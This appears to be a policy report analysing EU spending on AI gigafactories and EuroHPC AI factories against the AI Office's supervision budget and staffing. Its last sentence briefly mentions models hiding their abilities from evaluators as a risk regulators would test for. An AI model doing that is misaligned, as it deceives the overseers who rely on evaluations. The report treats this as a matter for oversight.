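Several groups have announced that they intend to bid. The five companies behind the Nordic-Baltic project plan sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). All four countries are in Lot 1. Spain is competing in Lot 2 through a consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. Portugal's state development bank is directing the country's bid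 for Sines.

Preparing a bid also appears to be difficult. The tender specifications alone run to 133 pages. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that the Spanish project was far from meeting the EU's timetable. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were following the Portuguese project but were worried about bureaucracy.

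The repeated delays fit this explanation better than a complete lack of interest. Still, the 76 expressions of interest from 2025 are a poor guide to how many bids will arrive, because a consortium could submit one without having its financing, a national commitment and a detailed construction plan. Good evidence of demand will come only after 30 December for the large sites and 4 February for the medium ones.

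### Who will use the gigafactories?

EuroHPC JU argues that public bodies acting as anchor customers will make the projects less risky and help attract private investment. With five years of guaranteed purchases, a consortium can borrow more easily and perhaps at a lower interest rate. The EU also gets computing time for its money, which a grant would provide only if it came with conditions.

The argument is sound but limited, because the EU and the host country together pay for at most 34% of the computing infrastructure over five years (17% each). The consortium has to earn the rest from other customers, along with the cost of the building, electricity and staff, and any profit for investors.

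Open Future objects that the gigafactories' main customers could be large American cloud companies. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new capacity in Europe's commercial data centres. They are attractive tenants because their big contracts help the owner recover its investment quickly. A gigafactory consortium that needs to convince its bank would have the same reason to approach them.

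The tender explicitly allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to become anchor customers alongside the public bodies, particularly in the first phase. They can run their own services on the capacity they buy, and these services may be exempt from the gigafactory's general sovereignty conditions, such as the requirement to keep data under EU jurisdiction. Public money could therefore help finance a site that strengthens the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

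EuroHPC has included some safeguards:

- A company under European control has to coordinate each consortium, and the entity that runs the site must be established in the EU.
- The consortium has to screen users across the whole site, including those who get their computing time through a cloud company.
- A public governance body must approve access by non-EU organisations that could threaten the EU's security or strategic interests.
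- Bidders have to explain how they will move from a few large customers to a broader European customer base, with a timetable.

These rules address security better than market power. Screening can keep out a dangerous user, but it does not stop an American cloud company from reselling computing time to ordinary European businesses. The plan to broaden the customer base addresses that problem more directly. However, the tender does not appear to cap any one customer's share of capacity, so much will depend on how strictly EuroHPC judges and later enforces the plans.

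There is a reasonable case for accepting the cloud companies anyway. They would pay for their own computing time, and their contracts could keep a project from failing. Public customers would still get the time they bought. A half-empty gigafactory with only European users would do little for European independence, especially if its owner went bankrupt.

Open Future's objection is a forecast, since no consortium has won and no customer list is public. The bids should provide better evidence, because EuroHPC requires them to demonstrate demand, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts from future customers. If most of those come from American cloud companies, the forecast will have been largely right.

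American companies will probably receive much of the money because they make most of the suitable chips. El Derecho reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain hardware. The tender encourages European chips for the second phase but does not require them. Its software terms are stricter, and each site is expected to use a European-controlled system within four years of opening.

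Open Future also questions whether Europe needs computing centres of this type and size. It points out that the EU is betting on future demand from European companies, researchers and public bodies, and that the investment steers AI development towards very large facilities. If the demand does not appear, the EU's direct exposure is limited to the computing time it has agreed to buy, which is at most €1 billion under the first contracts. The consortia and their lenders would bear most of the loss.

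## How much EU money has gone into the EuroHPC AI factories?

The EU expects to pay up to about €1.3 billion for the AI factories and their antennas, half of the €2.6 billion announced for them. By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC had signed contracts for six AI factory machines, with an EU share of about €486 million. The €10 billion that the Commission cited for AI factories when it launched InvestAI covers much more, including ordinary supercomputers.

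### Three rounds and 13 antennas

EuroHPC chose the 19 AI factories in three rounds. Germany, Poland and Spain have two each.

| Date | Host countries | EU and national money | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain, Sweden | €1.5 billion | Five new, one upgrade (Spain), one already on the way (Greece) |
| 12 March 2025 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland, Slovenia | About €485 million | Four new, two from earlier projects (France, Germany) |
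| 10 October 2025 | Czech Republic, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain | Over €500 million | Six new |

The amounts add up to about €2.5 billion. They come from EUbusiness' *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories* (2024), Agence Europe's *EU boosts its artificial intelligence development capacity through new AI factories* and ERA Portal Austria's *EU expands AI Factories network and launches AI Antennas* (2025).

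EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a March slide deck, gives €2.6 billion for the factories and antennas together. The antennas therefore seem to account for about €100 million at most. The antennas, which EuroHPC selected in October 2025, link more countries to the network, including some outside the EU. For example, the British antenna in Edinburgh works with the AI factory in Stuttgart.

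### Who pays for an AI factory?

The EU may pay up to half the cost of buying an AI factory's supercomputer and up to half the cost of running it, including support services, according to a European Parliament summary of the 2024 rules. The host country and its partners pay the rest. EuroHPC owns the machine but can transfer it to the host five years after it passes its acceptance test.

The EU's half comes from two programmes. Digital Europe pays for the computers, and Horizon Europe pays for related services, such as help for start-ups.

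The largest contract so far is for LUMI-AI in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC JU (2026) signed it with the manufacturer Bull for €387.8 million, which covers the purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. Six countries share the half that the EU does not pay. Norway is contributing €20.4 million, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). If all of that goes towards the contract, the costs divide as follows:

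| Who pays | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU, from Digital Europe | 193.9 | 50% |
| Norway | 20.4 | 5% |
| Finland, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Poland | 173.5 | 45% |
| Total | 387.8 | 100% |

EuroHPC and the six countries will share out the computing time in line with what they paid, so EuroHPC will control half of it.

The contract does not cover electricity, operating staff or services for users. If these cost a hypothetical €20 million a year, the EU could pay up to another €10 million a year. The contract also excludes LUMI-IQ, the factory's planned quantum computer.

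Upgrades can receive the same share. EuroHPC is paying half of the roughly €129 million cost of expanding MareNostrum 5, an existing supercomputer in Barcelona. Spain is paying €60 million, according to the Government of Spain's *Awarded the extension of the supercomputer PaulNostrum 5* (2026; machine-translated title). That leaves about €4.5 million for Portugal and Türkiye.

As with the gigafactories, some of the national money may itself come from the EU. Portugal's research funder, FCT, appears to be paying the country's share from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, though the amount is tiny.

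### What EuroHPC has bought, and what is running

All six contracts are for factories from the first round. The seventh factory from that round, in Greece, uses DAEDALUS, a supercomputer that EuroHPC was already installing.

| AI factory | Announced | Contract (€ million) | EU half (€ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, Spain (upgrade) | January 2026 | 129.0 | 64.5 | EuroHPC JU |
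| HammerHAI, Germany | March 2026 | 55.0 | 27.5 | EuroHPC JU |
| Mimer, Sweden | April 2026 | 29.8 | 14.9 | EuroHPC JU |
| IT4LIA, Italy | April 2026 | 290.0 | 145.0 | EuroHPC JU |
| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | July 2026 | 80.0 | 40.0 | EuroHPC JU |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | August 2026 | 387.8 | 193.9 | EuroHPC JU |
| Total | | 971.6 | 485.8 | |

Progress on the later rounds is slower. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page, EuroHPC's board approved the tender for PIAST, a Polish machine from the second round, in autumn 2026. It had chosen the site about a year and a half earlier.

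An AI factory can open before its new computer arrives. The factories in Finland and Luxembourg have served start-ups and smaller companies since April 2025, using the older LUMI and MeluXina supercomputers. The German factory in Jülich is next to the JUPITER supercomputer, which is already running.

Most of the new capacity is still to come. Installation of MeluXina-AI was due to start in autumn 2026. CSC, the Finnish centre that will host LUMI-AI, expects it to be ready in the second half of 2027 (*Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). That is more than two and a half years after EuroHPC chose the site. The French factory's supercomputer, Alice Recoque, is also due in 2027.

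EuroHPC expects the programme to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold once it has installed all 15 new supercomputers and the Barcelona upgrade.

### How much of the €10 billion is for AI factories?

About a quarter of the €10 billion, €2.6 billion, is for AI factories and antennas. The slides describe the €10 billion as the overall investment in "supercomputing infrastructures and AI Factories" for 2021–2027. The remaining €7.4 billion or so is for other supercomputing, including machines EuroHPC planned before AI factories existed.

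The Commission was less careful in February 2025, when it presented the €10 billion as public support for AI factories. EuroHPC had by then chosen only seven factories, worth €1.5 billion. The Commission can fairly argue that the older supercomputers are part of the programme, since AI factories already use some of them. But adding the €10 billion to earlier supercomputer budgets would count much of the same money twice.

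The €2.6 billion seems to contain much less old spending. Three of the 19 factories rely on supercomputers from earlier projects: DAEDALUS in Greece, JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. The totals for their rounds limit how much of those machines the figure could include:

- In the first round, the six contracts account for €972 million of the €1.5 billion. The remaining €528 million or so has to cover services, running costs and experimental equipment as well as anything counted for DAEDALUS.
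- The second round's €485 million is only a quarter more than the price of LUMI-AI. It has to pay for four new supercomputers, so it can hardly include the full cost of JUPITER and Alice Recoque, two of Europe's most powerful machines.
- All six factories in the third round are getting new computers.

#### The EU's share

The rules allow the EU to pay up to half, so its share is at most €1.3 billion of the €2.6 billion and at most €5 billion of the €10 billion.

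The EU's share of the €10 billion is probably closer to €4 billion. EuroHPC JU gives its total budget as €8.2 billion. If national governments match the EU's contribution, the EU's share of that budget is €4.1 billion if private members contribute nothing and €3.65 billion if they reach their target of €900 million.

The private members are unlikely to contribute that much. They had promised €420 million for an earlier set of projects but provided only €18.4 million, all of it in kind, according to Science|Business. The European Court of Auditors noted that EuroHPC had not given them more opportunities to contribute, as ERA Portal Austria (2025) reports. The shortfall is also a reason to doubt the Commission's claim that the €10 billion would unlock more than ten times as much private investment. The evidence is indirect, though, because the claim was about AI investment generally rather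 than contributions to EuroHPC.

### EuroHPC's money in 2025 and 2026

Under the regular plans, EuroHPC was to receive about €325 million from the EU budget in 2025 and €416 million in 2026. The table gives planned commitments in millions of euros. The figures come from the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026) and *Financial Programming 2026-2027*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Total |
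|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe | 201.6 | 288.0 | 330.6 | 820.2 |
| Horizon Europe | 123.1 | 128.1 | 125.8 | 376.9 |
| Total | 324.7 | 416.1 | 456.4 | 1,197.1 |

The AI factories get only part of this money, because EuroHPC also funds research projects, quantum computers and other supercomputers.

The Commission's 2025 proposal to expand EuroHPC's mandate included another €891 million: €115 million in 2025, €586 million in 2026 and €190 million in 2027. The figures come from the proposal's financial statement, reproduced by EU Monitor. The Commission planned to take €760 million of this from other parts of Horizon Europe, including about €75 million from research on food, natural resources and the environment.

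Most of the €891 million is probably for the gigafactories, which, along with quantum technology, were the main additions to the mandate. If none of that money overlaps with the regular plans, EuroHPC's EU commitments for 2026 come to about €1 billion, of which the AI factories could receive at most about €416 million. The final amounts may differ, since EuroHPC's board had amended the 2026 work programme and budget nine times by mid-November.

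The contract dates give a better idea of when the EU took on obligations for the new machines. EuroHPC signed the Barcelona contract at the end of 2025 and the other five in 2026. Counted by signing date, the EU committed €64.5 million in 2025 and €421.3 million in the first eight months of 2026.

EuroHPC can have paid very little for new AI factory computers in 2025, because it signed only one contract for them, at the end of the year. It was also paying for older machines and for services. Its 2026 accounts will be the first to show substantial payments for the new computers. EuroHPC published its 2025 accounts on 30 June 2026, so the 2026 accounts should appear in mid-2027 if it keeps to the same timetable.

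Ten new supercomputers from the second and third rounds still seem to lack contracts. The EU's half of the cost of those two rounds is about €490 million, including services, while Digital Europe's planned contribution to EuroHPC in 2027 is €330.6 million. This does not prove a shortfall, because EuroHPC may also be able to use money from earlier years. But EuroHPC has little room for large price increases before the current EU budget ends.

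### Why AI factory money is firmer than gigafactory money

EuroHPC owns the AI factories' computers but would only rent time at the gigafactories. The EU can pay up to 50% of the computing costs for AI factories, compared with up to 17% for gigafactories. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks gigafactories look more like a public subsidy for private companies than a traditional EU-funded public resource.

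The money for AI factories is also more certain than the money for gigafactories. EuroHPC has signed contracts for over a third of the EU's maximum of €1.3 billion for them, but none for the gigafactories. It has not yet ordered most of the AI factory machines, so the money is not "largely committed" in that sense.

AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and the public owners of an AI factory bear that loss. They also bear much of the cost of delays, which at a gigafactory would fall on the consortium.

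### Is any computing time reserved for AI safety?

EuroHPC does not appear to reserve any AI factory time or funding for AI safety research or for the AI Office's own tests. Its March 2026 slides list the ways to get computing time, and none is specifically for safety. Scientists can apply for anything from small trial runs to very large projects, and companies have separate "playground", "fast lane" and "large scale" options.

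Safety researchers can still apply for computing time on the same terms as everyone else. The most suitable option is probably the one for scientific projects that use AI or large amounts of data, which offers a fixed amount of time over 12 months after a review of about a month. That wait is reasonable for a research project but too long for a regulator that urgently needs to test a new model.

The rules seem to allow a reservation. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported in May that, under the agreement on AI factories, their supercomputers should primarily be used to "develop, test, evaluate and validate" large general-purpose models. Legislators were probably thinking of developers testing their own models, but the wording could also cover tests by a regulator.

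EuroHPC already sets aside supercomputer time for another EU project, Destination Earth, which builds digital models of the planet to help prepare for climate change and disasters. In October 2026, EuroHPC published a decision to give the project access in 2027 and 2028. The Commission could seek a similar arrangement for the AI Office.

The closest thing to safety funding is a €25 million call from April 2026 for projects that help the AI factories and antennas work together. Its aims include promoting "trustworthiness and compliance", according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026). But the call mainly funds coordination, and helping companies follow the rules is different from researching whether their models are dangerous.

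Reserving a useful amount of computing time for the AI Office need not cost much. MeluXina-AI will have 1,008 AI chips, and EuroHPC's half of the machine equals 504 chips. If EuroHPC gave the AI Office 5% of its half, the Office would have about 25 chips running all year. That share represents €2 million of the EU's €40 million contribution to the contract, less than the roughly €3 million a year the Office's outside safety contracts are worth.

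Those chips would be most useful for testing models whose developers publish the underlying files, since the Office could run the models itself. The system will also have isolated environments for sensitive data, which could help keep the Office's tests secret. Extra computing power would help less with supervising closed models, which run on their developers' own servers. To test those, the Office mainly needs the companies to give it access.

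## How large is the gap when every figure is put on the same basis?

The firm EU money for the gigafactories is about 22 times the yearly cost of the AI safety unit. Adding the EU's share of the AI factory contracts signed so far raises that to about 33 times. On a crude comparison, InvestAI's €200 billion is about 8,300 times one year of the AI Office's costs.

The corrected multiples are still large, but they do not show that the Office has too little money. The cost of supervision depends mainly on how many models and companies the Office must supervise, and investment in European computing has little effect on that number.

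### From €200 billion to €200 million a year

The AI Office costs roughly €24 million a year: about €21 million for staff and overheads, and €3 million for outside contracts. Dividing €200 billion by that sum gives the ratio of 8,300 to one. The comparison has four faults:

- It sets many years of investment against one year of costs.
- It sets mostly private money against public money.
- It sets a target against actual spending.
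- It sets equipment against salaries.

The Office's total also covers too much, because about half of its staff work outside the two main supervisory units. Using only the safety unit's cost, about €9 million a year, makes the starting ratio even higher. The table shows the investment figure after each correction.

| Correction | Investment figure | Multiple of the safety unit's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
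| None | €200 billion | 22,000 |
| Remove the private pledge | €50 billion | 5,600 |
| Remove national, EIB and remaining private money | At most €8.5 billion | 940 |
| Remove money that is not firm | €1 billion | 110 |
| Divide by five years | €200 million a year | 22 |

The first correction is to remove the investors' €150 billion, because the Commission does not control it. News reports are sometimes unclear about who controls the money. DW reported that EuroHPC would collect and distribute the €30 billion for the gigafactories, but under the tender private investors finance the sites themselves.

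The second correction is the least certain, because the Commission has not published a breakdown of the €50 billion. If the EU's share were €2.5 billion instead of €8.5 billion, the multiple at this step would be about 280. The final result would not change, because the last two steps use the amounts in the gigafactory tender.

Excluding money that is not firm changes the gap most, and is also the correction most likely to be reversed. If the next EU budget provides the conditional €4 billion, most of the excluded money will have to be counted again.

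The last correction spreads the €1 billion over the five years in which the EU would pay for computing time. The EU will probably pay the gigafactories nothing in 2026 and 2027, while the safety unit costs about €9 million each year. Over the framework contract's full six and a half years, including construction, the €1 billion averages €154 million a year, or 17 times the unit's cost.

No calculation can fully correct for comparing equipment with salaries. The comparison is slightly fairer because the EU will pay for computing time, and the price of that has to cover electricity, staff and software as well as chips. Some of the money would also buy safety tools. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) include "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" among the ready-to-use services, along with tools for checking that a system complies with the AI Act. The tender sets no separate amount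 for them, and they would help the gigafactories' customers rather than the AI Office.

### Adding the AI factories

The EU's half of the six AI factory contracts is about €486 million. EuroHPC buys the machines outright, so comparing this cost with five years of rented computing time requires spreading it over the machines' useful life. Five years is a reasonable period because EuroHPC can transfer a machine to its host five years after the acceptance test.

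On that basis, the EU spends €97 million a year on the new machines, about 11 times the cost of the safety unit. This is a low estimate because it leaves out the EU's share of electricity, operating staff and user support.

The result is very different if each contract is counted in full when EuroHPC signs it. The contracts signed in the first eight months of 2026 committed the EU to about €421 million, or 47 times the safety unit's cost for the whole year. This figure is a fair account of what the EU committed in 2026 but a poor guide to a normal year, because EuroHPC does not buy a machine as expensive as LUMI-AI every year.

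The next table collects the results. The ranges in the last column come from the high and low estimates of the safety unit's cost, about €13 million and €7 million a year.

| | Headline figure | EU money | Firm EU money | EU money per year | Multiple of the safety unit's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion | About €1–8.5 billion | About €1 billion | €200 million | 16–28 |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | Up to €5 billion | Up to €1 billion | €200 million | 16–28 |
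| AI factories and antennas | €2.6 billion | Up to €1.3 billion | €486 million | €97 million | 8–14 |
| AI factories and gigafactories together | €32.6 billion | Up to €6.3 billion | €1.49 billion | €297 million | 24–42 |

The yearly amounts use only firm money. InvestAI and the gigafactories have the same result because all of InvestAI's firm EU money is for the gigafactories, so adding the two rows would count it twice. The EU's own Digital Skills and Jobs Platform could lead readers to a similar mistake, because it described the original gigafactory fund as "another €20 billion" on top of the €200 billion, whereas the Commission had included it in the total.

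The law caps the EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC under the current budget at €4.12 billion, according to Warso and Keseru. That averages €589 million a year over seven years, about 65 times the cost of the safety unit. The cap also covers quantum computers and supercomputers for ordinary science, so the average for AI computing must be lower.

### What would change the result?

The multiple depends heavily on which parts of the Office and which EU money are included. This table uses the central cost estimates.

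| EU money included | € million per year | Safety unit (€9.0 million) | Safety and regulation units (€13.6 million) | Whole AI Office (€24 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm gigafactory money | 200 | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| Firm gigafactory money and signed AI factory contracts | 297 | 33 | 22 | 12 |
| Gigafactories with the conditional €4 billion | 1,000 | 111 | 74 | 42 |
| Gigafactories with the conditional €4 billion, and the maximum for AI factories | 1,260 | 140 | 93 | 52 |

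Counting the whole Office cuts the multiple for the gigafactories from 22 to 8. This is generous to the Commission, because it counts people who fund robotics research or encourage companies to adopt AI as part of the safety effort. The middle column is probably the fairest for supervision as a whole, since the regulation unit's lawyers help investigate companies.

Including the conditional €4 billion has a larger effect, raising the multiple fivefold. But the EU may never contribute the full amount, even if the next budget is generous, because its share is limited to 17%. At the site costs the Commission expects, that limit would hold the EU's total contribution to about €4 billion, or €800 million a year, and the multiple would be 89.

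The safety unit could be larger by the time that money arrives. If half of the 38 additional staff announced in July 2026 joined it as contract agents, its yearly cost would rise to about €11.4 million. The firm gigafactory money would then be about 18 times the unit's cost.

The table also assumes that the safety unit will keep its current funding, although most of its staff probably depend on a programme that ends in 2027. Once EuroHPC signs the gigafactory contracts, the EU will be legally bound to buy computing time into the 2030s. It has no similar obligation to keep 40 people in the safety unit. Counting only committed funding on both sides would therefore widen the gap in later years.

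A much bigger uncertainty is what else counts as safety spending. Horizon Europe may fund research on making AI safe, but its AI spending is hard to total. If the programme spent €20 million a year on such research, adding that to the safety unit's €9 million would cut the multiple for the gigafactories from 22 to 7. The tables therefore compare spending on computing with spending on supervision, not with everything the EU spends on AI safety.

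### Comparisons by other researchers

Nobody seems to have published a ratio of EU spending on AI safety to EU spending on AI computing. Several researchers have made related comparisons, though some of these comparisons mix different kinds of figures.

The EU's 2018 target was €20 billion a year for a decade, which adds up to €200 billion, the same as InvestAI's total. Warso and Keseru describe InvestAI as a tenfold increase on the 2018 target, but this compares InvestAI's total with the 2018 annual figure. If InvestAI's total covers five years, as the private pledge does, it comes to €40 billion a year, twice the 2018 target.

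Warso avoids this problem in a separate article by comparing yearly amounts. She sets the Commission's €1 billion for AI in industry against the OECD's estimate of €257 billion for 2023. About €224 billion of that total went on putting AI to use rather than on research and development. About €64 billion of that €224 billion was public money, and the Commission's €1 billion is less than 2% of this public spending.

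Her comparison has no figure for safety, but it shows that most public money for AI in Europe does not come from the Commission and so is missing from the EU-level figures. A ratio for all public spending would be far higher than 33, although it would also have to include spending on the national authorities that enforce the AI Act.

The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* presents work by the research group Eticas on whether EU funding supported the EU's promise to lead on trustworthy AI. It covers how the EU distributes the money, who receives it and how far the EU's stated values guide the choices. This question is broader than safety, because a grant for a hospital system could meet high ethical standards without addressing the risks of the most capable models.

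Outside the EU, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares AI investment with funding for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. The report describes the known resilience funding as small. Its examples include up to £4 million in British seed grants, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and $500 billion pledged over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

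That comparison has some of the same faults as the one with InvestAI, because it compares pledges with money already invested. The report's list of resilience funding also includes a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, which is not small compared with $33.9 billion. But the pledge also covers other causes, and the report gives no separate amount for resilience.

In a proposal for a European AI research institution, the Centre for Future Generations states that the AI industry spends about 2% of its research and development budget on safety, compared with 50–90% in other industries. The 50–90% figure depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. Clinical trials, for example, test both whether a drug works and whether it is safe.

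The safety unit's €9 million is about 3% of the combined yearly total for the unit, the AI factories and the gigafactories. That is close to the 2% calculated the same way for companies' research spending, but the similarity is a coincidence because the 3% covers a public authority's spending on supervision and computers.

In European Business Review in December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, compared staff instead of money. He wrote that about 30 people were implementing the AI Act, compared with more than 150 at AISI, the British institute. His numbers are now out of date, but comparing two bodies that do similar work is a better guide to staffing needs than comparing either one with a supercomputer.

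### Can a ratio show underfunding?

The case against using these ratios is that supervision costs do not rise in proportion to investment in computing. The AI Office mainly supervises models from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which do most of their training outside Europe. Doubling EU spending on gigafactories would not lead those companies to release twice as many models. The Office's workload would grow only if the new sites helped more European developers build very capable models.

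The multiple can also fall when nothing changes at the Office, so it is not a good measure of underfunding. If the EU cancelled every gigafactory, the multiple for the gigafactories would fall from 22 to zero, but the safety unit would still have the same 40 people to test the same models.

The Commission's financial statement for the AI omnibus, available from the Council of the EU, justifies the AI Office's extra posts by the larger number of AI systems the Office would supervise, not by investment. It also uses that number as an indicator of progress. The number of systems is at least connected to the workload, though one very capable model could take more work than a hundred simple systems.

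The usual reply is that a ratio still shows priorities. Budgets are limited, and one EU programme, Digital Europe, pays for both supercomputers and many of the Office's staff. Warso and Keseru argue that EU policy has moved from regulating AI to building it, and that changes in the scale and focus of investment reflect this shift.

Two announcements in the summer of 2026 partly support this argument. On 30 July EuroHPC opened the gigafactory tender, with up to €1 billion of firm EU money. A day later the Commission presented its enforcement team and the 38 additional staff, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). At the standard rate for contract agents, they would cost about €4.8 million a year, so the new money for gigafactories is about 41 times the new money for supervision. New spending is a better measure of current priorities than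 total spending, which also reflects decisions made years ago.

In percentage terms, however, supervision grew much faster than computing. Between 2021 and 2024 the Commission raised its staffing estimate for the AI Act from 10 people to 100. The cap on the EU's contribution to EuroHPC rose by only a third, from €3.08 billion in 2021 to €4.12 billion, though this was a much larger increase in euros. The percentage comparison makes the Commission look somewhat better than it should, because the 2021 estimate was for a law that gave the Commission only a small role.

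The multiple of 22 is also weak evidence that the Commission values computing 22 times as much as safety. Chips are expensive and supervisors are relatively cheap, so even a government that cared most about safety would spend more on computing as soon as it bought one large machine.

Economists instead ask what additional safety spending would achieve and what people would give up for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this choice for AI developers. Computing power used for safety research cannot serve customers, and research that delays a new system also delays its benefits. In the paper's simulations, spending a limited safety budget early did almost as well as the best rule tested. The model is about research rather than regulation, but it suggests that the timing of safety spending can matter as well as the amount.

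The paper also mentions that in 2025 the economist Charles Jones asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, should fund safety research. To receive all of the firm EU money, the seven gigafactory sites must together spend about €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure. A 1% tax on that spending would raise about €59 million, or about €12 million a year over five years, which is more than the safety unit's estimated cost.

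With a levy on the gigafactories, the EU would be taxing sites it also supports, and the consortia could pass some of the cost back to it in the price of computing time. Income from the levy would fall if companies built fewer data centres, even if the number of models to supervise stayed the same.

The ratios are more useful for judging what the EU can afford. Doubling the safety unit's budget would cost about €9 million a year, or 4.5% of the firm yearly funding for the gigafactories. If the unit does need more people, the limits on the Commission's administrative budget and the difficulty of hiring specialists are more convincing reasons for its small size than a general lack of EU money for AI.

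## Does the AI Office have enough people and money for its task?

The AI Office probably does not have enough people and money if its task includes checking independently whether the most capable models are safe. It has enough staff to question the companies behind those models and study their answers, but too few technical specialists to test every important model thoroughly. The people it plans to hire in 2027 will have new duties of their own.

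Hiring is a bigger problem for the AI Office than money. A supervisory staff more than twice the present size would cost roughly €24 million a year, but the Commission has struggled to fill even the posts it had already planned.

### What the Office may do to model providers

The Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The first two columns below follow Lawfare's account of the Office's powers, and the third gives the kind of work each power involves.

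| Power | What it allows | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and safety reports | Writing precise questions and checking long technical answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary | Specialists, secure computers and tests the developer has not seen |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Evidence strong enough to survive a court challenge |
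| Fines (Article 101) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A formal case against a company with many lawyers |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore pay up to €15 million, and one with €10 billion up to €300 million.

Before the Office demands access to a model or orders a measure, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This takes far less staff time than a long investigation.

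The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and may intensify them now that it has formal powers. The Office has held these talks since 2025, according to a European Commission Q&A. Companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more trust. The Office can therefore concentrate its staff on companies that did not sign, which can expect more requests for information.

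Once a case becomes formal, the AI Office needs lawyers as well as engineers. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes draft procedural rules that cover everything from requests for source code to the final fine.

The AI Office has less work for now because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally do not have to comply until August 2027. But this exemption covers few of the models that matter most for safety, because the leading companies have replaced theirs since August 2025.

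### The systems added by the omnibus

The AI omnibus, which the Council had formally adopted by early July 2026 according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), gave the Office finished products to supervise as well as models. They fall into two groups, as Politis explains:

- AI systems from the company that also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI supplies both.
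- AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

National authorities supervise most other systems. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on an OpenAI model, the Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the chatbot.

The Commission proposed centralising oversight of "a large number of AI systems", according to the text published by the Council of the EU. In *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January that Italy, Germany and other governments objected and wanted to limit the Commission's new role and keep sensitive areas for themselves. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a later negotiating text with more restrictions on the Commission. The final law still gives the Office oversight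 of both groups of systems.

The new work arrives in stages. Chatbots have had to tell users that they are machines since August 2026. On 2 December the labelling rules for AI-generated content began to apply to older systems, and a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The rules for most high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The delay gives the Office more than a year to recruit, but its workload will rise again just as the EU moves to a new seven-year budget.

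The Commission justified the 38 planned hires by the work the omnibus would give the Office. If the new staff do that work, the Office will have hardly anyone extra to supervise the most capable models. It could even have fewer people for that than it has now, depending on where the Commission finds the 15 people it planned to move from other tasks.

The Office has plenty of other work under the AI Act. In November it was consulting on a template for certain users of high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

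### How many companies and models must it supervise?

The AI Office seems to have at least 30 companies to oversee. In August 2026 it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The total is probably higher, because the Office wrote only to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

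Far fewer companies make models with systemic risk, but they take up most of the safety unit's time. They have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so the Office should have a good count of these companies, though it does not seem to have published it.

The table therefore uses three invented cases. It divides an assumed 44 working weeks a year among the models released that year. The figure of 21 specialists is the minimum that Virkkunen's answer to Parliament implies.

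| Companies | New models per company each year | Models each year | Weeks of work per model, 21 specialists | Weeks of work per model, all 40 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 92 | 176 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 31 | 59 |
| 15 | 4 | 60 | 15 | 29 |

In the middle case, three specialists could spend about ten weeks on each model if they did nothing else. The Office's outside contracts for model safety cover five kinds of risk, from biological weapons to manipulation, so each risk would get about six weeks of one person's time. If specialists spent half their time on incidents, guidance and meetings, each risk would get about three weeks.

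Three weeks is enough time to read a company's safety report critically and repeat a few of its tests, but not to design new experiments on, for example, whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators.

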